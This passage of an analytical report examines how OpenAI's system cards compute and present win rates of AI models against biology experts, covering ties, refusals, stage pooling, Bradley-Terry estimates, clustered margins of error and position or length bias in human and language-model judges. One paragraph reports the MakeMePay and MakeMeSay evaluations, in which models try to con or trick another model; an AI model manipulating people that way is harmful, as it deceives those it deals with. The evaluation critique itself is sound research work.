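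### Three ways to count ties, and a fourth

Suppose that in 100 comparisons of answers about running a DNA gel, a model wins 45, ties 25 and loses 30. Its win rate depends on how the analyst treats the ties. The last column shows what a model exactly as good as the experts would score if it also tied 25% of the time.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate | Score of an equally good model |
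|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | (45 + 12.5) / 100 | 57.5% | 50% |
| Dropped | 45 / 75 | 60% | 50% |
| Counted as non-wins | 45 / 100 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Counted with the wins | 70 / 100 | 70% | 62.5% |

A 50% win rate means parity with the experts only if ties count as half a win or are excluded. A reader who compared the 45% figure with 50% would conclude that the model was worse than the experts, even though it won 1.5 times as many comparisons as it lost.

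Dropping ties makes any lead look bigger. Here the model is 7.5 points above parity when ties count as half a win and 10 points above when they are dropped. The effect grows with the share of ties. A model that wins 6 comparisons, loses 4 and ties 90 also has a 60% win rate with ties dropped, but 51% with ties counted as half. The 51% figure describes the result much better, because evaluators could hardly tell the two sets of answers apart.

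### What happens if evaluators must choose

OpenAI asked its evaluators to judge "which response does better" and does not mention a tie option. If there was none, evaluators had to pick a winner even when the answers seemed equally good.

If evaluators picked at random between near-equal answers, the model would win about half of those pairs. The expected win rate in the gel example would be 57.5%, the same as counting ties as half, though the guessing would add some noise. But people rarely choose at random. If evaluators settled close calls by picking the longer answer or the one they read first, the model could win all 25 or none, so the win rate could be anywhere from 45% to 70%.

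A good argument for forcing the choice anyway is that an evaluator in a hurry might mark a tie to avoid a hard decision, and having to choose can reveal a slight but real preference. But the win rate then no longer distinguishes answers of similar quality from answers that differ widely in both directions. GPT-4o's 51.5% on accuracy could mean that its answers were nearly always about as accurate as the experts', or that they were much better half the time and much worse the other half. The second possibility is more worrying because some of its answers would then be far better than an expert's.

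### Refusals

Refusals cause a bigger problem than ties because a model's safety training determines which questions it refuses. OpenAI published no overall win rates for its post-mitigation models because of refusals. Counting each refusal as a loss would have measured how often the model beat the expert across all questions, while dropping refusals would have measured how often it did so when it answered.

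A hypothetical test has five stages with 100 comparisons each. Before safety training, a model wins 70 comparisons at each of three stages and 45 at each of the other two. After safety training, it gives the same answers at the three stages where it won 70 and refuses every question at the other two.

| Version and method | Wins / comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 300 / 500 | 60% |
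| After, refusals count as losses | 210 / 500 | 42% |
| After, refusals dropped | 210 / 300 | 70% |

The 42% is the chance that a person who asks the launched model a question gets an answer that an evaluator would prefer to the expert's. That is reasonable to measure for a product, but it is weak evidence of ability, since a model that answered every question and was worse than the experts could also score 42%. It would also understate the danger if the refusals failed.

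The 70% measures the quality of the answers the model does give, but it covers only three of the five stages, the ones where the model does best. The win rate rose by 10 points even though safety training improved none of the answers. It would have fallen if the model had refused at its strongest stages instead. In both cases, the win rate on three stages is not comparable with another model's result on all five.

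Counting refusals as losses also makes more sense for some criteria than others. An evaluator would presumably find a refusal less accurate than an expert's procedure, but a one-line refusal is very easy to understand and contains no procedure to carry out. OpenAI does not explain what evaluators did when one answer was a refusal.

Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI did publish results that include refusals. In the MakeMePay test, a model plays a con artist and tries to get a donation from GPT-4o. The pre-mitigation o1-preview succeeded in 25.8% of 1,000 conversations and the post-mitigation version in 11.6%. For o1-mini, the rate fell from 14.8% to 0.7%. OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to refusals, which stayed in the total and so counted as failures. In MakeMeSay, where a model tries to trick another into saying a codeword, OpenAI likewise divided wins by all conversations, including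 those in which the model broke the rules by saying the word first.

Those tests measure how often a model succeeds in manipulating someone, so a refusal counts as a failure. The expert comparison measures how good an answer is, so leaving out the post-mitigation totals was defensible. OpenAI could still have reported how often each model refused at each stage, along with its win rate at the stages where it answered. The January 2025 card gives slightly more detail on the rubric-graded version of the questions, on which OpenAI found that post-mitigation models "reliably refuse".

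Pre-mitigation models may also refuse occasionally. OpenAI does not report how often, but the effect on win rates is probably small. If o1-preview had refused 1% of the time and OpenAI had counted those refusals as losses, its accuracy win rate on the questions it answered would be 73.1% instead of 72.4%.

### Combining the stages

OpenAI's published win rates are "aggregated across stages", which could mean either of two calculations. Pooling divides the total wins across all stages by the total number of comparisons, so stages with more comparisons count for more. The alternative is to compute a win rate for each stage and take the unweighted average.

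The two can differ a lot. Here is an invented test on a student project to copy a piece of DNA and check its length.

| Stage of the project | Comparisons | Model wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Ordering supplies | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| Copying the DNA | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Running the gel | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Writing up | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| **Pooled** | **500** | **340** | **68%** |
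| **Equal weight per stage** | | | **60%** |

The model beats the experts overall by either method, but loses badly at planning. Pooling the comparisons raises its win rate by 8 points because most of them come from the two stages where the model is strongest.

Both averages are valid. Pooling makes the best use of the data if the stages are similar, but it reflects whatever mix of questions the tester chose. Weighting the stages equally keeps that mix from determining the result, but a stage with only a few comparisons adds a lot of noise. For a project that fails if any stage fails, the lowest win rate may matter more than either average.

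OpenAI's data probably differ between stages. When OpenAI graded long-form answers against a rubric, every model it tested did poorly on ideation, and the o1 models did well on the other four stages. A pooled win rate could hide the same pattern if the comparison included ideation.

Pooling stages can even rank the worse model higher. Suppose Model X wins 80% of 100 comparisons at an easy stage and 40% of 300 at a hard one, for a pooled rate of 50%. Model Y does worse at both stages, winning 75% of 300 easy comparisons and 35% of 100 hard ones, but its pooled rate is 65%. Testers can prevent this effect, an example of Simpson's paradox, by giving every model the same mix of stages. OpenAI does not report whether it did so, and it added models over three rounds, so the mix could have changed from one round to the next.

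### Comparing two models through the experts

The cards report how each model did against expert answers but not how the models did against each other. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, offers a way to estimate the missing result. It gives each competitor a single strength, s, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

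Equivalently, the log-odds of A beating B equal s_A − s_B. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below.

Setting the experts' strength at 0, the accuracy results give:

- o1-preview: ln(0.724 / 0.276) = 0.96
- GPT-4o: ln(0.515 / 0.485) = 0.06

The difference is 0.90, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.90) is 0.71. The Bradley-Terry model therefore predicts that evaluators comparing o1-preview and GPT-4o directly would find o1-preview's answer more accurate about 71% of the time. This is almost the same as o1-preview's win rate over the experts because GPT-4o and the experts were nearly level. The same calculation for understanding predicts that o1-mini would beat GPT-4o 39% of the time.

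These predictions assume each competitor has one strength that applies against every opponent. They fail when preferences are non-transitive, meaning A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. This can happen even if every evaluator is careful and consistent. Suppose three answers to the gel question differ on three points, and an evaluator prefers whichever answer is better on more of them.

| Point | Best | Middle | Worst |
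|---|---|---|---|
| Gel strength | o1-preview | Expert | GPT-4o |
| Order of steps | Expert | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
| Quantities | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Expert |

In this invented case, o1-preview beats the expert on gel strength and quantities, and the expert beats GPT-4o on gel strength and order. A Bradley-Terry calculation would therefore make o1-preview the clear favorite over GPT-4o. But GPT-4o wins the direct comparison because its answer is better on order and quantities.

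OpenAI's persuasion results allow a rough check of predictions like these. In ChangeMyView, GPT-4o outscored human arguments 78.1% of the time and the post-mitigation o1-preview did so 81.8% of the time. From these rates, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that o1-preview would beat GPT-4o in 56% of direct comparisons. In a separate test, people chose between short political messages by the two models and preferred o1-preview's 53.9% of the time. The prediction for o1-mini was much further off: 38% or 39%, depending on the version, when the two versions won 46.8% and 48.3%. The tests used different kinds of writing, so these errors may not come from the formula, but the 71% figure deserves similar caution because it is a guess at a result that OpenAI could have measured by showing evaluators both models' answers.

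### Adding ties to the model

The basic Bradley-Terry model does not allow ties. Two extensions do, and both are easier to write with a = e^s_A and b = e^s_B.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper's version, from 1967, assumes that evaluators call a tie when the difference they notice is too small:

P(A wins) = a / (a + θb)

P(B wins) = b / (b + θa)

Ties make up the rest. With a larger θ, evaluators need a bigger difference to pick a winner, and with θ = 1 there are no ties.

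Roger Davidson's version, from 1970, adds a separate term for ties:

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

Here ν sets how common ties are. It has no effect on the ratio of wins to losses, which is always a to b.

For the 45 wins, 25 ties and 30 losses in the gel example, the two versions give slightly different estimates of the win rate if evaluators had to choose. Davidson's gives 60%, the same as dropping the ties, and Rao and Kupper's gives 58%, close to counting each tie as half a win.

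### GDPval, a test that publishes its ties

OpenAI has since run a much larger expert comparison on ordinary office work and released figures for ties. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and engineering. The professionals averaged 14 years' experience, and a typical task took them about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared unlabeled work by people and AI models, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average.

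Patwardhan and colleagues specify several details that the biorisk cards do not. They generated three answers per model for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each answer, for nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each of the 44 occupations supplied five tasks, so all had equal weight. They also broke the results down by sector, occupation and task length, and found that models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours.

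The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reported results in three forms for GPT‑5.2 Thinking, GPT‑5.2 Pro and, as a baseline, the older GPT‑5. The other rows below are derived from these results.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties (reported) | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
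| Clear wins (reported) | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| "No ties" (reported) | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Win rate, ties as half | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Win rate, ties dropped | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| Rao-Kupper prediction | 37.1% | 60.9% | 67.4% |

OpenAI's headline figure was the share of wins or ties, which rose by 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking. Clear wins rose by only 14 points, so more than half of the gain came from ties. GPT-5.2 Thinking still won far more often than it lost, 49.8% to 29.1%, but counting ties with wins makes its lead over the professionals look much larger.

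OpenAI does not explain how it produced the "no ties" figures. They don't match the results of dropping ties, but they are close to the results of counting each tie as half a win, and within 0.2 points of the Rao-Kupper predictions for all three models. This would make sense if graders had to pick a winner and split the near-equal pairs about evenly. If so, forced choice did little to distort the GDPval win rates, which is mildly reassuring about the biorisk comparisons.

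The tie rates also give a sense of how many near-ties a forced choice might hide. Suppose 21% of o1-preview's pairs in the biorisk test were about equally accurate and evaluators split them evenly. Its 72.4% win rate would then consist of about 62% clear wins and 10% near-ties decided in its favor, with clear losses in only 17% of comparisons. The calculation is only illustrative, because GDPval covers computer-based work and leaves out physical tasks and tasks that need a lot of tacit knowledge.

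Even when a paper reports ties, a 50% parity line can mislead if the score counts ties as wins. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* compares the top model's 74% of wins and ties with a 50% parity line. If 14% of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals would win 43% and score 57% on that measure.

A win rate counts all losses the same, but GDPval offers some evidence that they vary in severity. Patwardhan and colleagues took work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's and asked other experts how bad it was. The most common rating was acceptable but not as good. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic". In 23% of cases, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

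By April 2026, the share of wins or ties on GDPval had reached 84.9% for GPT-5.5, compared with 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). OpenAI did not separate wins from ties this time, so the figures show that GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons but not how many it won outright. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

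## How precise the published win rates are

OpenAI reported o1-preview's accuracy win rate to a tenth of a percentage point, as 72.4%. The true rate is less certain than this precision suggests, because different evaluators, answers or questions would have produced a different number. The text of the three system cards gives no margin of error for any win rate. The September chart labels each bar with its win rate but gives no number for the uncertainty.

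Under a few assumptions, the estimated margin of error ranges from under 3 percentage points to about 18, depending mostly on how many questions the test had, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

### The margin if every comparison were independent

Assume that OpenAI split the 5,575 comparisons in the September 2024 card evenly among the five model versions, so that each had 1,115. Assume also that the comparisons were independent, meaning that the result of one gives no clue to the result of another. The standard error, which measures how much a win rate would typically vary if OpenAI repeated the test, is then

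standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons. For o1-preview's accuracy, this is √(0.724 × 0.276 / 1,115), or 1.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 2.6 points. If the assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

Assuming that the comparisons were evenly split affects the margins of error less than assuming that they were independent. With half as many comparisons, o1-preview's margin of error would be 3.7 points. If OpenAI had collected almost no comparisons for the two post-mitigation versions, which refused on some stages, o1-preview's margin would be about 2.0 points.

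### What OpenAI calls "competitive"

The same calculation gives a rough check on the words OpenAI used for its results.

| Model and criterion | Win rate | 95% interval, if independent | OpenAI's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, understanding | 50.6% | 47.7–53.5% | Competitive |
| GPT-4o, accuracy | 51.5% | 48.6–54.4% | Competitive |
| GPT-4o, ease of execution | 54.1% | 51.2–57.0% | Competitive |
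| GPT-4o, understanding | 61.2% | 58.3–64.1% | Competitive |
| o1-mini, accuracy | 67.4% | 64.6–70.2% | Outperformed |
| o1-preview, understanding | 69.5% | 66.8–72.2% | Outperformed |

"Competitive" fits the top two rows, where the interval includes 50%, but it understates GPT-4o's result on understanding. A win rate of 61.2% means that evaluators preferred the model's answer about 1.6 times as often as the expert's, and the whole interval is well above 50%. By this measure, GPT-4o beat the experts on understanding and had a slight lead on ease of execution.

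OpenAI does not define the word or give a cutoff for it. In December, OpenAI used the word again for GPT-4o, but said o1 outperformed the experts on understanding, with a 69% win rate. A reader who skipped the chart would conclude that the reasoning models were the first to write clearer answers than the experts, when GPT-4o was already 11 points above parity.

There is a possible defense of OpenAI's wording, which is that the real margins are much wider than the ones in the table.

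### Why the comparisons are not independent

The 44 evaluators each judged many pairs. They might differ in how strictly they treat missing quantities, for example, so two verdicts from the same person are more alike than two from different people. The few expert answers recur across pairs, so verdicts on pairs that share an expert answer are correlated too.

The number of different questions probably affects precision most. Suppose the model always recommends the wrong gel when asked how to check a DNA fragment. If 200 comparisons use that question, the model will lose most of them on accuracy. Those losses are strong evidence that the model is bad at this question, but they are little help in predicting how it would do on another one.

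The September card contains a few hints that the test had only about one question per stage. OpenAI refers to "the four physical success biothreat information questions" in the rubric-graded version and lists four stages in brackets: acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The chart of those results averages each stage's score over 200 trials, which would make sense if the model answered one question 200 times. OpenAI's January 2024 study used one task per stage. And 5,575 is 5 × 5 × 223, so it divides evenly among five model versions and five questions.

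This evidence is not conclusive. One number in 25 is a multiple of 25 by chance, and 200 trials could also be 20 questions answered ten times each. In the January 2025 card, OpenAI refers to four "steps" where it had previously written "questions". The question set may also have changed. Righetti pointed out in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* that GPT-4o alone scored about 0% on the long-form questions in the September card, although novices using GPT-4o had scored 50–70% a month earlier. He suggested that working with a person might explain the gap, but OpenAI could also have changed the questions or the scoring, and it did not say whether it had.

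### How much clustering widens the margin

Statisticians call a group of related results a cluster. The usual way to estimate the effect of clustering is the design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error):

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of comparisons in each cluster, assuming all clusters are the same size, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between two verdicts from the same cluster. If ρ is 0, the verdicts are unrelated and clustering doesn't reduce precision. If ρ is 1, every verdict in a cluster is the same, so a cluster of 200 comparisons gives no more information than a single comparison.

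The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect. OpenAI has not published ρ, so the figures below are calculated with an assumed value of 0.1, a fairly weak correlation.

| How o1-preview's 1,115 comparisons are grouped | m | Design effect | Margin on the 72.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 2.6 points |
| By evaluator (44) | about 25 | 3.4 | 4.9 points |
| By question, if there are five | 223 | 23.2 | 12.6 points |
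| By question, allowing for having only five | 223 | 23.2 | 17.9 points |

With five questions, the 1,115 comparisons carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The interval in the last row is wider still because five questions give only a rough idea of how much questions vary. The standard correction replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 2.78, the t-distribution value for five questions.

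Even with the widest margin of error in the table, the interval for o1-preview's win rate against the experts is 54.5% to 90.3%, which is entirely above 50%. If ρ were above about 0.16, however, the interval would include 50%.

A ρ of 0.1 means that o1-preview's true win rate varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 14 points. That is plausible for questions as different as how to obtain a material and how to grow more of it, but the variation could easily be larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of AI tests by a researcher at Anthropic, gives some real values. It reports standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in related groups, calculated both with and without allowing for the groups.

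| Test | What the questions in a group share | Increase in standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | A reading passage | 1.1 times | about 0.1 |
| MGSM | The same math problem, in different languages | 1.9 times | about 0.3 |
| DROP | A reading passage | 3.05 times | about 0.5 |

The last column applies the design effect formula to Miller's figures, and is approximate for the two reading tests because their groups vary in size. The correlations are between a model's scores on related questions, so they may not apply to experts' verdicts on a single question. They still suggest that a correlation of 0.1 is not pessimistic. At 0.3, o1-preview's margin with five questions would be about 22 points before adjusting for the small number of clusters.

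Accounting for clustering also changes how well the word "competitive" fits the results. With five questions and a ρ of 0.1, GPT-4o's margin on understanding is 13.8 points, so its 61.2% win rate is compatible with parity. o1-mini's margin on accuracy is 13.2 points, so its 67.4% is still above parity. OpenAI's wording happens to separate the results in the same way, but there is no sign that OpenAI did this calculation. With the larger multiplier for five clusters, o1-mini's result would also be compatible with parity.

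### Why more evaluators cannot make up for too few questions

If OpenAI had hired ten times as many evaluators and collected 11,150 comparisons for o1-preview, but still used only five questions, the margin of error would have fallen from 12.6 points to 12.4, assuming ρ was 0.1.

A win rate has error from noise in the verdicts on each question and from the luck of which questions are in the test. Having more people judge each question reduces only the first. Miller makes the same point about having a model answer each question repeatedly. In his example, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each one twice cuts the variance by a third, answering it six times cuts it by five-ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

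Adding questions narrows the margin much more than adding evaluators does. Spreading the original 1,115 comparisons over ten questions would give a margin of 9.1 points, and spreading them over 50 would give 4.6. But writing questions is harder than finding evaluators, because each new question would also need a set of expert answers.

If the claim is only that o1-preview beat the experts on these particular questions, the choice of questions adds no error, and roughly the 4.9-point margin applies. But a malicious person would ask different questions from OpenAI's, so to say anything about the model's general ability, the analyst has to treat the questions as a sample from a larger pool, as Miller recommends.

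If OpenAI wrote one question for each of the five stages, the 12.6-point margin would be too wide. The test would then cover every stage, so only the choice of question within each stage would be random, but the margin also counts real differences between stages as sampling error. One question per stage isn't enough to estimate how much too wide the margin is, because a hard stage and a hard question would produce the same result. Two or three questions per stage would make it possible to separate the two effects.

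### Three ways to calculate a better margin

OpenAI has the individual verdicts, so it does not need to guess ρ. It could use any of three standard methods.

**Clustered standard errors** directly measure how much results vary between clusters, which here are questions. Suppose o1-preview's win rates on five questions were 52%, 65%, 73%, 82% and 90%, invented figures that average 72.4%. With equal numbers of comparisons per question, Miller's clustered formula gives a standard error of 5.9 points and a margin of 11.6. The formula works well with hundreds of clusters, as in his examples, but underestimates the error with only five. Correcting for this raises the margin to 18.3 points.

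**A bootstrap over questions** imitates repeating the test. A computer draws five questions at random from the original five, allowing repeats, and calculates the win rate. One draw might include the 52% question twice and leave out the 90% one. After thousands of draws, the spread of the results gives the margin. The computer must draw whole questions with all their comparisons, because drawing individual comparisons would treat them as independent and give the 2.6-point margin again. With only five questions, the bootstrap margin is also too narrow, at about the same 11.6 points as the uncorrected formula gives.

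**A mixed model** can handle several kinds of clusters at once:

log-odds of a win = average + evaluator effect + question effect + expert-answer effect

A mixed model estimates how much each effect varies and uses that to calculate the uncertainty in the average. This method suits the expert comparisons best, since each verdict belongs to an evaluator, a question and an expert answer. Five questions are still too few to estimate well how much questions vary. OpenAI was familiar with the technique, having used it elsewhere in the September card to test whether a patient's race, gender or age affected the models' decisions.

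These methods also apply to the gap between two models. On accuracy, o1-preview was 5 points ahead of o1-mini. If every comparison were independent, the margin on that gap would be 3.8 points, and o1-preview's lead would be statistically significant. With five questions and a ρ of 0.1, the margin would be about 18 points. Miller recommends comparing models question by question, so that a question that is hard for both affects the gap less. If the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, this would reduce the margin to about 13 points, which would still leave their ranking on accuracy uncertain.

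These calculations are not difficult. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a free software library for them, every method in the library is decades old, but AI testers lacked a convenient tool.

### What the reporting standard asks for

The STREAM checklist, which set the requirements for human baselines described earlier, has 28 items in six categories. McCaslin and colleagues designed it for benchmarks, including human-graded ones, and not for uplift studies or open-ended probing by experts. Expert comparisons are closest to human-graded benchmarks, so most of the items on questions, graders and results apply.

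| What the checklist asks for | What OpenAI's cards give for expert comparisons |
|---|---|
| Number of questions | Nothing |
| An example question and answer, redacted if necessary | Nothing |
| Graders' qualifications, number and recruitment | Biology experts with PhDs; 44 or 46 of them; nothing on recruitment |
| Grading instructions, and whether grading was blind | One short phrase per criterion; nothing on blinding |
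| Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements | Nothing |
| Level of agreement between graders | Nothing |
| Summary scores | Win rates in September and December; only a ranking in the January text |
| A measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs | No margins in the text; an exact total of comparisons in September only |
| Model versions and safety measures | Pre-mitigation or post-mitigation, with an explanation of the refusals |

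The cards report the scores and the last item best, and the items needed to calculate a margin of error worst.

OpenAI had published more statistical detail for its January 2024 study. It tested whether access to GPT-4 raised the number of people scoring at least 8 out of 10, named the significance test it used, and put raw data in an appendix.

Other companies' reports had similar gaps. Reed and colleagues compared three reports from spring 2025 that all included versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave labeled confidence intervals for the test, while OpenAI's on o3 and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 did not. Readers need the label because an error bar showing one standard error is about half as long as one showing a 95% interval. None of the three reports gave an example question for any of its chemical or biological benchmarks.

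The checklist is weak on this point because McCaslin and colleagues let developers choose the measure of uncertainty. Their sample wording gives an interval based on ten runs of the full test. Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary, but not how much the result depends on the choice of questions. A company could therefore meet the item on uncertainty by reporting the 2.6-point margin. The item on the number of questions provides some protection, because a reader who saw that the test had only five questions would have reason to doubt the margin.

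A small table would be more useful than either item alone. OpenAI could list each question by number, without its content, and give the model's wins and total comparisons for each one. Anyone could then calculate the margin by question.

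## Position, length and style as sources of bias

Adding questions to a test reduces random variation, which the margin of error describes, but it doesn't reduce bias. If evaluators favor the answer they read first, or the longer one, a test with ten times as many questions would give the same wrong win rate with a smaller margin of error.

OpenAI's one precaution against these biases was to reformat the expert answers. It does not report which answer evaluators saw first or how long the answers were.

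### How order enters the win rate

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears, such as first or on the left. The Bradley-Terry model can include it with one extra term, an approach that *DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting the verdicts of language-model judges, credits to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977:

log-odds of a model win = q + d, if the model's answer comes first

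log-odds of a model win = q − d, if it comes second

Here q is the model's advantage in quality and d is the order effect, which is positive when it favors the answer that comes first.

Suppose a model answers questions about running DNA gels and wins 60% of comparisons when its answer comes first and 50% when it comes second. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 and 0. Half their sum gives q = 0.20, and half their difference gives the order effect, d = 0.20. A q of 0.20 corresponds to a win rate of 55%, which is what the model would score if order had no effect. The measured win rate depends on how often the model's answer came first.

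| Share of comparisons with the model's answer first | Measured win rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 70% | 57% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 0% | 50% |

A tester can get the 55% win rate by showing the model's answer first in exactly half the comparisons, or by tossing a coin each time to decide the order. The coin is almost as good in a large test. With 1,115 comparisons, it would put the model first in 47% to 53% of them about 95% of the time, which would move this win rate by no more than 0.3 points.

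Balancing the order leaves one distortion, which is that a strong order effect pulls the win rate toward 50%. The effect decides many comparisons by itself, and those split evenly between the model and the expert. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) gives the example of a language-model judge that automatically picks the first text 80% of the time and picks the AI-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. The AI-written text would then win only 58% of comparisons overall. In the gel example the pull is less than a tenth of a point, so it matters only for judges that very strongly favor one position.

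### How much order sways people

The best measurements of position bias in people come from Bing. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, showed 1,000 untrained judges the same two pages of search results side by side. One page had a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% of judges preferred it, and when it was on the right, 21% did. Among experienced judges, being on the left raised preference by only about 2%, based on more than 50,000 judgments of about 5,000 pairs, each shown five times in each arrangement.

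Other studies of people also found little position bias. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared chatbot answers in several languages, repeated 10% of its pairs with the two answers swapped, and the human evaluators were more than 90% consistent on average. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) analyzed preference data in which the answers appeared in random order, and people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. Some individuals could still favor the first answer and others the second, but these biases would largely cancel out in a win rate.

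None of these judges compared long laboratory procedures. An evaluator who reads two long protocols in a row may remember the second better, or may be tired by then and read it less carefully. Expertise and pay should reduce the effect of order, as experience did at Bing, but nobody has published a measurement for long protocols.

In the worst case, OpenAI always put the model's answer first. Evaluators would then have to choose the first of two equally accurate answers 72% of the time for order alone to explain o1-preview's 72.4% accuracy win rate. Bing's untrained judges had an order effect of about 0.29 on the log-odds scale, which means they would choose the first of two equal options 57% of the time. Removing an effect of that size would lower o1-preview's win rate to about 66%. Order could more easily account for GPT-4o's 51.5%, because a gap of 3 points between the two arrangements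 would erase that lead. That gap is only slightly larger than the 2% found among experienced judges.

An order effect would also have little effect on the ranking of the models, provided OpenAI used the same arrangement for all of them. It would then shift every model's log-odds by the same d, which cancels when one model's log-odds are subtracted from another's.

### How much order sways language models

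Researchers have studied position bias far more in language models that act as judges than in human evaluators. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues ran more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 such models. These results don't carry over to biologists, but they matter to anyone considering replacing human evaluators with an autograder.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 as judges by giving them the same pairs of answers in both orders. A judge with no position bias would give the same verdict both times.

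| Judge | First answer wins in both orders | Second answer wins in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2% | 1.1% | 86.8% |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0% | 4.2% | 64.8% |

In the remaining cases, the judge called a tie in one order but not the other. The stronger models were much more consistent, but even the most consistent one changed its verdict in about one comparison in eight.

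Newer or more expensive judges can still have position bias. When Claude Haiku 4.5 compared summaries of news articles in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose the second text in both orders 794 times and the first text in both orders only once. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also found that judges favored the last answer, though less on factual questions than on matters of preference. Long answers can make position bias worse. In one of the two datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs.

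Position bias can reverse the result of a comparison between people and AI. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) used a language model to compare video edits by people with edits by AI systems. The human edits won 55.6% of the time when they came first and 20.2% when they came second, so a tester who always showed them first would have concluded that people were ahead. Averaging the two orders gives people a win rate of 37.9%, while the log-odds formula gives 36%. Averaging therefore overstates the human win rate by about 2 points because it pulls the result toward 50%. Repeated runs in the same order gave very similar results, so rerunning the test without swapping the order would not have revealed the bias.

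### Showing each pair in both orders

The most thorough remedy is to judge each pair twice, once in each order. Here are invented results for 100 pairs of gel answers that fit the earlier example, in which the model won 60% of the time when its answer came first and 50% when it came second.

| Result across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Model wins both times | 45 |
| Expert wins both times | 35 |
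| First answer wins both times | 15 |
| Second answer wins both times | 5 |

In the 20 pairs in the last two rows, the verdict followed the position rather than the answer. Counting only the consistent verdicts gives the model 45 wins out of 80, or 56%. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026), which compared two chatbots, kept every pair, counting a win only if both orders agreed and a tie otherwise. If each tie counts as half a win, this rule gives 55%, the same as the balanced average.

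The two figures differ because inconsistent pairs tend to be close. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most measured inconsistency are often those that matter least when ranking systems. Discarding inconsistent pairs makes the lead look bigger, as dropping ties does.

The method has practical problems with human evaluators. A biologist who sees the same two protocols again an hour later will probably remember the first verdict and repeat it. Giving the second order to a different biologist avoids this, but then some inconsistent verdicts will reflect ordinary disagreement between people. Judging each pair twice also doubles its cost, and the money might be better spent on new questions. Repeating a tenth of the pairs, as *PARIKSHA* did, would be enough to estimate d. For the win rate, randomizing the order gives most of the benefit at almost no cost.

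### Longer and more fluent answers

Length bias is a tendency to prefer the longer answer regardless of what the extra words contain. Fluency bias is a tendency to prefer smooth, confident writing regardless of what it says. Changing the layout removes position bias but not these two biases, because length and style are part of the answer.

In OpenAI's January 2024 study, people tended to write longer answers with GPT-4, perhaps only because those without it left out details they had found. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect a difference in length in the comparisons, where the expert answers also come from people who had the internet but no model. An expert may know how long to run a gel and leave it out, and the evaluator can judge only the written answer.

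Detail can also make an answer seem more credible than it is. External red teamers who tested o1-preview before its release noted that it was more convincing than GPT-4o in some fields because its answers were more detailed. OpenAI warned that people might therefore trust its invented facts more. The red teamers' observation was an impression rather than a measurement, but an experiment with school examiners found something similar.

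In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (2022), ten experienced examiners ranked physical education exam papers. The researchers made two versions of some papers, one with the student's wrong answers and one with several of those answers replaced by blanks. Both versions were worth the same under the official marking scheme. The examiners still ranked the versions with blanks lower, by the equivalent of about 5 marks out of 60, apparently because wrong answers looked better to them than blanks.

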